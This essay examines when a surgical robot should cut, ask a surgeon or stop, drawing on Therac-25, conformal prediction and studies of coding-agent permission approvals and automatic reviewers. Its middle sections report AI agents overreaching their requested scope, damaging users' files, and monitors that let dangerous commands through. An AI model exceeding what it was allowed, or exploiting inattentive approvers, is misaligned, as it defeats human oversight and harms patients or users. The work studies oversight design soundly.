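Suppose a robot is about to cut what its software has identified as the cystic duct. It can cut at once or ask the surgeon to confirm. Six quantities determine which is better. The values below are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units of harm to the patient.

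| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposed act is wrong | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if the robot performs a wrong act | 1,000 |
| d | Catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the surgeon rejects | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of pausing to ask | 2 |
| f | Chance that the surgeon refuses a correct act | 0.05 |
| G | Loss from that refusal | 10 |

If the robot cuts without asking, the expected loss is p × L, or 20. If it asks, the patient always bears the cost of the pause. The surgeon may also miss an error or refuse a correct cut, so

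expected loss from asking = c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × G

Asking is better when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

The left side is the harm asking prevents, 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16. The right side is the harm asking causes, 2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.49. Because 16 is greater than 2.49, the robot should ask.

The robot does better to act than to ask if either of two things changes. If the surgeon catches only one error in ten, asking prevents 2 units of harm and causes 2.49. If the patient is bleeding heavily and a pause causes 40 units of harm, asking prevents 16 and causes 40.49.

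A hospital using real numbers would have to decide how many minutes of extra anaesthesia are as bad as one severed bile duct (L). This is a value judgement, but it often doesn't need to be precise. In the first example, asking is worth the delay unless L is below about 156, which is less than a sixth of the assumed value.

### Stopping, and what to do if nobody answers

The robot can also retreat to a safe state and leave the surgeon to finish another way, for example by removing only part of the gallbladder. Suppose the loss from stopping, R, is 15 in a calm operation and 60 when a vessel is bleeding.

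| Situation | Cut at once | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 20 | 6.49 | 15 |
| Surgeon catches only 10% of errors | 20 | 20.49 | 15 |
| Heavy bleeding | 20 | 44.49 | 60 |

In the second row, asking is pointless, but cutting is still not the best choice. A robot whose supervisor rarely notices mistakes should stop more often, as long as stopping does little harm.

The best choice in the bleeding example also depends on what the robot does while it waits. If it can press on the vessel to reduce the harm of pausing from 40 to 5, the expected loss from asking falls to 9.49, and asking is again the best choice.

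If the surgeon does not answer, the delay has already happened, and the robot has to choose between acting and stopping. It should act only if the expected harm from acting, p × L, is less than the harm from stopping, R. It should therefore stop in the calm operation, where p × L is 20 and R is 15, but act on the bleeding patient, where p × L is 20 and R is 60. A defibrillator is an extreme version of the second case, because the patient will often die if it does not act.

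### Waiting for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area now or wait. Development was irreversible, and its benefits and costs were uncertain. They showed that if people will learn more later, keeping the area intact has an extra value, which economists call *option value*, because it leaves them free to use what they learn.

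Delay has option value only if it brings information that could change the decision. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of making an error that would do 1,000 units of harm. Moving its camera to a new angle would reveal 70% of such errors, but the delay would do 3 units of harm. The second look is worthwhile because it prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14 units. Waiting gave the defibrillators in MADIT-RIT new information, but a robot that waits without moving its camera gets none, so the delay only does harm, even if the cut is permanent.

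The same calculation limits what any check is worth. Even a perfect check could prevent an expected loss of only p × L, or 20 units, so the robot should never accept a delay that causes a greater loss than that.

Besides asking the surgeon, the robot could move the camera or request an X-ray of the ducts. It makes sense to start with checks that are quick and likely to expose a mistake. Some checks carry their own risks. Clearing more tissue gives a better view of the duct, but it can also damage the duct.

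### Estimating the chance of error

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and manufacturers have sometimes been far too optimistic. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a 1983 safety analysis by its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. The analysis left out programming errors, which later caused overdoses. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. With p that small, asking for confirmation would never seem worth the delay.

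If a robot runs on a trained model, the model's confidence in each option is another possible source for p. But models can be overconfident, so a confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the model is right nine times out of ten. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that corrects for this by checking the model's confidence against cases with known answers.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions. One of their examples is a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

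1. Researchers collect a set of example situations, called the calibration set, and label the correct action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. In each situation, a language model proposes four actions, to which the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The score for a situation is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
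4. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. With N situations sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the threshold q is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 situations and ε = 0.15, q is the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. A surgical version that assigned a confidence of 0.62 to "this tube is the cystic duct" and 0.31 to "this tube is the artery" would keep both options and ask. If the confidences were 0.90 and 0.06, it would keep only the first and act.

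The method guarantees that the correct option is in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the model is poor, because a worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. With a target of 85%, plans were correct 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

A correct plan can still go wrong when the robot carries it out. In the kitchen experiment with PaLM-2L, 87% of the robot's plans were correct when it had help, but it completed only 76% of its tasks. Without help, it completed 51%.

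Those failure rates may be acceptable for sorting rubbish, but surgery needs a much smaller ε, which requires more labelled cases. The smallest failure rate that N cases can support is 1 / (N + 1), so a target of one failure in a thousand needs at least 999 cases. With fewer, the method keeps every option, so the robot always asks.

### Why the guarantee does not cover one patient

The guarantee is an average over all the situations the robot meets. Suppose 1,000 patients have gallbladder operations and ε is 0.05, so the set may omit the correct duct in 5% of cases. It might do so in 9 of 900 patients with ordinary anatomy and 41 of 100 with unusual anatomy. Those 50 misses meet the guarantee, even though the method fails for about two in five of the patients who need it most.

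Also, ε does not give the value of p for the cuts the robot makes without asking. If a robot asks in 67% of cases and ε is 0.15, all of the misses could fall among the other 33%, in which case 45% of the acts it performed without asking would be wrong. A designer who put p = 0.15 into the decision rule could therefore underestimate the risk of error by a factor of three.

Unfamiliar cases cause a different failure, because the mathematics assumes that new situations come from the same source as the calibration set. A new camera, a different hospital or a duct and artery that have swapped sides can break that assumption. The model might then give the wrong tube a score of 0.97, leaving it as the only option in the set, and the robot would cut without asking for confirmation. A calibration set that left out unusual anatomy, as SRT-H's training data did, would offer no guarantee for patients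 who have it.

KnowNo also uses the same ε whether a mistake would misplace a toy or start a fire. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) argues that treating all contexts as equally uncertain either wastes effort in harmless contexts or gives too little protection in dangerous ones, so it makes the score depend on the context. In surgery, it would be simpler to start by calibrating separately for each irreversible step, with a much lower ε for cutting a duct than for moving a grasper.

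### Later systems

KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any plan the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call this unrealistic and separate two reasons for needing help. Their robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each with a *world model*, a trained model that forecasts what the cameras will show. A second model describes the results in words and judges which fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option.

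If one result remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the user wants the left or right hole. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and correct the movement. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in.

A surgical robot would also need to distinguish between asking the surgeon a question and asking the surgeon to take over, because the two requests take very different amounts of time. A surgeon can say "the left one" in a second but needs much longer to take control of the instruments. The new method's guarantee also depends on its world model. If the model predicts that the scissors will close around one tube when they would close around two, the calibration does not help.

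Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery*, applied conformal prediction to gallbladder surgery. Their system takes a spoken request such as "cut" and uses the camera image to determine which tool and tissue the surgeon means. In a test of 60 ambiguous requests that a person could resolve from the image, the system resolved 35 correctly, failed on nine and flagged 16 as uncertain, which would prompt a question to the surgeon.

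The 16 flags are encouraging, but the guarantee does not apply to this experiment because Davila and colleagues calibrated the system on different kinds of requests from those they tested. The 120 calibration requests were either clear from the start or impossible to resolve from the picture. The system also addresses only uncertainty about what the surgeon meant, so it may not flag a clear instruction to cut the main bile duct from a surgeon who has mistaken it for the cystic duct.

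Other researchers are trying to detect problems after a movement has begun. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a world model to detect failures in surgical robots that have learned by imitating people. A detector like this could prompt the robot to ask for confirmation it had no reason to seek at the start, if it detects the problem before the commit point.

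### The Therac-25 and the "P" key

Even a well-timed question is useless if the person approves without checking. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on people giving correct help, which amounts to assuming that d is 1. The Therac-25 accidents show that d can fall close to zero.

The machine could treat patients with X-rays or electrons. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The screen showed the settings as verified, but a software error had left the machine with a mixture of X-ray and electron settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a delivered dose of 6 units out of the planned 202.

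The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could neither see nor hear him. He died five months later. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads, and Leveson and Turner report that later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000.

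The operator had little reason to hesitate. *The Operator Interface*, a companion to the main account, describes error messages that were often just the word "malfunction" and a number. The operator's manual did not explain them. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The machine accepted "P" up to five times before it required a full reset. In training, the operator had learned that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

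Habit was only part of the problem. A careful operator might also have continued if they believed the display, because the usual response to an underdose is to give the rest of the dose.

Three weeks later the same operator treated another patient, and the same sequence of typing caused another overdose. This time the intercom worked, so she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and she ran into the room instead of pressing "P". The memory of the first accident may have helped too, but she now had evidence that did not come from the faulty display. The patient had already received a single dose, which was fatal.

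An earlier check had also become routine. Operators originally had to retype the treatment settings at the console, and the computer compared them with the settings on the machine. When operators complained that this was slow, the maker let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. A quick series of keystrokes replaced the independent second entry, and the copied settings would match the originals even if the originals were wrong.

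### How often people approve AI agents' requests

The most detailed recent data on routine approval come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Some of these commands, such as deleting a database, are hard or impossible to undo. Unlike in surgery, no patient is at risk, but the agents ask for permission so often that researchers can measure how users respond.

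Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness.

The same article reports a more informative controlled experiment. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the drop during a session.

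People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required, close to the value of f in the example.

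With the invented values for the other quantities, these catch rates give very different answers about whether to ask:

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Harm prevented (p × d × L) | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan, 18 requests | 11.9 | 2.49 |
| 17% | Anthropic, early in a session | 3.4 | 2.49 |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 1.0 | 2.49 |

The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that errors were common in Yan's experiment and very rare in Anthropic's. People tend to look less carefully for something they almost never find. If that explains the gap, a more reliable robot will lower d as well as p, and the benefit of asking will shrink faster than the robot's error rate. The supervisor of the robot that removed tumours from gel kidneys rejected about one plan in five, and so had plenty of practice in finding faults that a surgeon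 who had approved 500 correct cuts in a row would not have had.

People who are careful in one part of a job are not necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices approved actions this way more often than the others, perhaps because they used agents more. The sample was not representative, but the result does not support the idea that knowing the risks is enough to make people review actions carefully.

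### Raising the catch rate

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that each unnecessary request makes the next one less effective, which is another reason to save the surgeon's attention for the cuts. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users may just disagree with plans more often, but the difference is also consistent with people examining a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

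A confirmation request is easier to check when it shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that AI agents had done to users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The surgical equivalent would be "Perform step 9?" A better request would show the open scissors around the duct from two angles and name the structure the robot is about to cut. That would give the surgeon something to check, though nobody in these studies has tested it in surgery.

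Another group in Yan's experiment chose general rules before the simulated day began, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action separately. Setting the rules may have made the later requests seem safer. A surgeon who configures a robot to ask before each cut could likewise become more likely to approve its requests.

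In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained as an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier evaluation, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that blocking 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

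Having a person check commands after the software reviewer would have helped very little. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, compared with the roughly 16 they would have caught at their average rate. Commands that looked harmless to the software also tended to look harmless to people.

Ghanem (2026) models such shared mistakes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. If a machine's errors and a checker's misses were unrelated, an error would get through with probability p × (1 − d), where p is the machine's error rate and d is the share of errors the checker catches. When some cases are difficult for both, the true probability is higher by the covariance between errors and misses, a measure of how much the two rise together.

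For example, suppose that nine patients in ten have easy anatomy, where the robot errs 1% of the time and the surgeon misses 12% of wrong proposals. In the tenth patient, the robot errs 11% of the time and the surgeon misses 92%. The averages are still p = 0.02 and d = 0.8, as in the first example, so we would expect 4 wrong cuts per 1,000 operations to get through, but the actual number is about 11. The surgeon catches only 44% of the errors the robot makes, and the benefit of asking falls from 16 to 8.8. Asking is still worthwhile, but a test that spread planted errors evenly over easy and difficult patients would have overstated the protection.

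Ghanem also notes that people who read the machine's answer before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. A robot could ask the surgeon to mark the cystic duct on the screen before it displays its own choice, and stop if the two choices differ. Marking the duct takes a few seconds longer than pressing "yes", and it would not help if the camera view led both to the same mistake.

The best evidence for a stop that does not depend on a person comes from the Therac-20, an older radiation machine with the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students who edited the settings in unusual ways kept tripping its fuses and breakers. Its separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner describe the error there as only a nuisance. After the Therac-25 accidents, its maker added a hardware circuit that stops the beam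 after one pulse if the radiation is too strong. No comparable sensor identifies the cystic duct, so a surgical robot can copy this remedy only for hazards it can measure directly, such as excessive force or an instrument outside its permitted region.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation when a request would be hard to reverse. The Therac-25, by contrast, let operators resume with one key after a fault that nobody understood. A second prompt would probably add little if people approve it as automatically as the first, so the extra step should require new evidence, such as another camera view.

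A refusal also has to change what the machine does next. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. Anthropic's agent is designed to look for a safer way after its reviewer blocks an action. It stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is available, the program ends. Trying another way works for software tasks that have many acceptable solutions. If a surgeon refuses a cut because the robot has chosen the wrong duct, cutting that duct from another side is no safer, and the robot should hold still until the surgeon has identified the right one.

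## Law, standards and the dispute over who must decide

Manufacturers have wide freedom to choose when a surgical robot requires confirmation. Neither US nor EU law has a general rule that a machine must wait for a person before an irreversible step. Both treat surgical robots as medical devices, and regulators judge the safety of the whole product, including any confirmation step or stop function.

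### US clearance and approval

Surgical robots reach the US market by three main routes. Most take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows the FDA that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device may work differently, but not in ways that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If no suitable earlier device exists and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, as PROCEPT did for AquaBeam. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which usually requires clinical trials.

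None of these routes uses Yang's levels, so autonomy matters only indirectly. A robot that chose its own cuts would probably raise questions that a remote-controlled robot would not, and it might not qualify for the 510(k) route. A maker that removed a confirmation step from a cleared robot would probably need a new clearance, because the FDA requires one for changes that could significantly affect safety. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency asked makers of AI devices to describe how much of the work the device automates compared with current practice.

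The regulatory route affects how much autonomy makers want to offer. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through the 510(k) route and $94 million through a PMA. Clearance took 10 months from the first submission and approval took 54 months from the first contact with the FDA, so the two periods are not directly comparable. The figures are old, but such a large gap gives a maker a good reason to present a robot as an assistant and keep the surgeon's hand on the tool, whether or not that is safer.

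### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk, and an independent body has to assess all but the lowest-risk ones. One rule comes close to recognising autonomy. It puts a treatment device in Class III, the strictest class, if the device includes a diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. A robot that identified the cystic duct and then cut it would arguably fall under this rule, though its maker could reply that recognising anatomy is not diagnosis.

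The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. According to the provisions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people in charge must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

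These provisions leave the hardest parts to the maker. Article 14 does not define a safe state, and for a robot pressing on a bleeding vessel, the safe state is to keep pressing. A stop button does little for a surgeon who has 0.4 seconds to use it. A maker could try to meet the provision on automation bias with a warning in the manual, but a surgeon who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong cut. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who objects that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

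Article 14 requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two people normally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the article has no similar requirement for surgery.

Article 14 does not yet bind makers of surgical robots. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the high-risk requirements will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* puts the delay at one year. The requirements will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

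Many robots will be exempt even after August 2028. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A maker could therefore launch an autonomous robot in July 2028 and sell it for years. An update that let the robot cut without human approval should count as a significant change, but the maker would have a financial reason to argue otherwise.

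The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways AI can count as high-risk. Software intended solely for automation or convenience no longer qualifies, but according to Orrick, an AI system still does if its failure would endanger people's health. A maker therefore shouldn't be able to avoid the definition by describing a duct-cutting model as automation or convenience software.

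In March 2026 members of the European Parliament were considering moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations. Medical devices stayed where they were, though industrial machinery was moved. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, which gives the industry's view, describes the result as parallel requirements under two laws. To reduce duplication, the European Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

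The arrangement could change again before 2028. The Commission proposed reforming the device rules in December 2025, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept that proposal, with some additions. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

### Emergency stops

Engineers look to technical standards for more specific requirements. The standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, was published in 2019 and supplements IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. Standards like these are voluntary, but following them is the usual way to show a regulator that a device is safe.

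Under the general standard, a single action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must not create a new hazard, and the machine must stay off until someone deliberately resets it with a different action. The Therac-25 shows why the reset matters, because operators could restart it with one key after an unexplained fault.

The standard also lets a maker count an emergency stop as protection only if the operator is close enough and quick enough to prevent harm with it. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out relying on a stop button alone when a fast-moving tool is close to a blood vessel.

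### Licensing a robot like a surgeon

Yang and colleagues write that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, would be practising medicine as well as being a medical device. The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, so device law may not be able to cover everything such a robot does. In the United States, state boards license doctors, and hospitals decide which operations each surgeon may perform.

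Device regulators such as the FDA assess whether a product is safe for its intended use. Whether a patient should have an operation, or whether to leave part of an inflamed gallbladder behind, is a medical judgement that the FDA can leave to the surgeon. If a robot makes that judgement instead, no existing body is clearly responsible for checking whether it judges well.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA certify the safety of the robot's design and that the medical profession license or certify the "robotic surgeon", as it does human surgeons. A robot might then have to pass examinations and operate under supervision before working alone, and a board could withdraw its licence after bad results.

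Licensing a robot would differ somewhat from licensing a surgeon. A board can reasonably assume that a surgeon who passes an examination in May has much the same skills in June, but a software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight. Every copy of the robot also shares the same faults, so one mistaken licence could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals. The licence should therefore cover one software version and a short list of procedures, much like a hospital's permission for a surgeon to perform particular operations. If a fault is found, the board could at least suspend every copy at once.

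No US law has created such a licence for surgery, but similar ideas exist for prescribing drugs. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe if the FDA had authorised the system and the state allowed it. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval, after doctors have reviewed an initial batch. Starting with renewals makes sense because a pharmacist or doctor can often correct a mistake before it does much harm, which nobody can do once a surgical system has cut a duct.

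### Liability for an approval nobody could check

Suppose a surgeon approves a robot's cut beside a kidney tumour, but the tumour lies deeper than anyone could tell from the screen, and the robot cuts into it.

In a malpractice case, an American court would usually ask whether a reasonably careful surgeon would have done the same. If no surgeon could have seen the error, the approval itself was probably not negligent. The patient could still argue that the surgeon should not have used the robot for this tumour, or should have explained that its risks were partly unknown. Germany's highest civil court required that explanation from doctors who used ROBODOC.

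The patient could also sue the maker over a defective design or an inadequate warning. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. The 510(k) route generally gives makers no such protection. If highly autonomous robots need premarket approval, their makers may therefore be harder to sue than the makers of today's robots, and injured patients will have more reason to sue the surgeon.

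European law is moving in the other direction. A new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker also remains fully liable to the patient if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so a surgeon's approval of the procedure would not remove the maker's liability.

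In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (2022), Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues argue that greater autonomy makes it less clear whether surgeons, hospitals or manufacturers are responsible. They propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard trade terms that fix when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. A contract might, for example, make the manufacturer responsible for identifying the duct and the surgeon for deciding to operate. Such a contract would help a hospital and a manufacturer settle a dispute between them, but it would not bind a patient who had not signed it.

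The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little real control over it. Elish argues that the operator can protect the technology and its maker by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A surgeon who approves hundreds of cuts that nobody could properly check risks being blamed in this way.

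The Uber crash in Tempe partly supports this. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation, although investigators had also criticised Uber. But she was also at fault, because she had been watching a television show instead of the road.

Freeing surgeons from all liability would go too far, because it would remove a reason to look carefully. A fairer rule would hold them responsible for errors that they had the information and time to catch. If a maker counts the surgeon's confirmation as a safety measure, it should have to show that surgeons using its screen catch such errors. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes how decisions produced by an AI model could leave a surgical team unsure who is in charge. The surgeon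 might then keep the legal responsibility while losing some of the authority that justified it.

### What developers tell their AI agents

AI companies have written their own rules about irreversible actions, mostly for agents that work on computers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and that the company uses in training. It says that Claude should take particular care with potentially destructive actions, and that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Because waiting can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, for instance by making choices that people can easily see and reverse.

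This is close to the decision rule for surgery, with the question placed just before the commit point. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, the company's models should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and limit the side effects of their actions. Neither document gives numbers for how likely or how serious an error must be before the agent should ask, so the model has to judge that itself.

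Such text applies only partly to robots. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-purpose Claude models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A general-purpose model directing a robot might well ask before telling it to cut. But in a system like SRT-H, the low-level policy that moves the instruments learned by imitating people, without training on a document about caution.

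In Google DeepMind's AutoRT project (2024), a language model chose tasks for robots in office buildings, subject to a "robot constitution" that ruled out tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. Those rules would forbid surgery. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too high, and a person with a physical switch watched them. A surgical robot needs the same kind of backup, because a written rule influences which actions a model chooses but cannot physically prevent a wrong movement.

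### Keeping the surgeon in the loop

Researchers also disagree about what surgical robots should eventually become. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, argue that robots should enhance surgeons, not replace them. They regard handling unexpected events as the ultimate test of a robot against a human, and they thought AI was still far from passing it. They also found no study that had measured how full or partial autonomy affected patients. They propose instead a robot that adapts to its surgeon, using measurements such as eye movements, heart rate and muscle activity to estimate skill, stress and intent. Such a robot might detect that a surgeon was tired or looking elsewhere, and wait before asking for approval.

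Their evidence supports caution more than a permanent limit. Battaglia and colleagues themselves call a human in the loop critical "at least in the near term". Their review focused on keyhole surgery, so the lack of outcome studies does not extend to ROBODOC, whose trials gave mixed results, or Aquablation, whose trials gave mostly favourable ones. AI has also improved a great deal since 2021, although SRT-H's work on eight pig gallbladders does not show that it can handle the unexpected in a living patient.

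The best reply to this position is that keeping a person in the loop does not always make the patient safer. Rescuers who had to press a button to deliver a shock withheld more necessary shocks than unnecessary ones, and people who approve many requests tend to stop checking them. Yang and colleagues add that surgeons' dexterity may decline as robots do more of the work. A surgeon who rarely operates by hand would then be the backup for the cases the robot could not manage. Keeping surgeons in charge permanently therefore also requires keeping them in practice, perhaps by having them do some operations without the robot.

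### Raising autonomy one task at a time

Many researchers prefer to hand tasks over to AI one at a time. A December 2025 workshop of researchers, clinicians, companies and US agencies concluded that autonomy in medicine would be "incremental, layered, and human-centered", as Wachs (2026) reports in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*. The workshop was meant partly to build support for a new research centre, so its consensus is not independent evidence. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts a similar arrangement, in which surgeons supervise robots and make the high-level decisions.

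This approach assumes that researchers can test tasks separately and that the results still hold when a robot does several in a row. The first assumption is reasonable, because researchers can check how well a robot holds a camera over thousands of operations before anyone lets it cut. The second is doubtful, because SRT-H clipped and cut tissue that people had already dissected. If another robot did the dissection and left the duct half hidden, both robots might perform as well as they did in separate tests and the patient could still be injured.

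A more serious objection is that a robot could go from holding the camera to performing most of an operation, one small task per update, without any regulator or hospital ever deciding whether it should. The surgeon's job would meanwhile shrink to watching, which people do badly. Regulators could deal with this by requiring separate evidence and permission for each irreversible step, however small the software change. They should also require a test of the whole operation whenever a robot takes over a new part of it.

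### Operating where there is no surgeon

The case for full autonomy is strongest where the alternative is no operation. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites an estimated global shortfall of about 143 million operations a year. Wachs describes interest in autonomous surgery for battlefields, disasters and remote areas, and a programme at the US health research agency ARPA-H to speed up the development of autonomous surgical robots.

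Supporters assume that an AI should be compared with the care the patient would otherwise get. Suppose a wounded soldier has an 80% chance of dying without surgery, a 30% chance with a robot and a 5% chance with a surgeon. A city hospital should not use the robot in place of a surgeon, but if the nearest surgeon is a day away, the robot would save half of such soldiers. Requiring confirmation from someone who cannot be reached would amount to refusing treatment.

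A place without a surgeon often also lacks an anaesthetist, donated blood, sterile equipment and reliable power, and a surgical robot replaces none of these. There may also be no one who can repair a mistake such as a cut bile duct. If a gallbladder operation can wait a week, moving the patient is usually better than sending a robot.

Poorer regions could also end up with machines that richer ones would reject, and "no surgeon available" could become an excuse for not training any. Autonomy is therefore much easier to justify as a way to save a soldier bleeding to death than as a general answer to the shortage of surgeons. A remote surgeon may be able to confirm the cuts while the connection holds. If the connection fails, the robot should go on alone only when stopping would probably do the patient more harm.

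## How to test where a machine should stop and ask

Before a hospital or regulator lets a robot cut without permission, it needs evidence that the robot stops when it should. Experiments on surgical robots usually report task success, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the job. That figure is almost no help in judging when the robot should have asked.

### What to count

Together with the surgeons' catch rate, four measures describe the boundary between acting and asking:

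- **Wrong acts done alone:** irreversible steps that the robot got wrong without asking anyone.
- **Missed questions:** cases in which the robot should have asked but did not, even if its act turned out to be right.
- **Needless questions:** cases in which the robot asked although the situation was clear and its proposal was correct.
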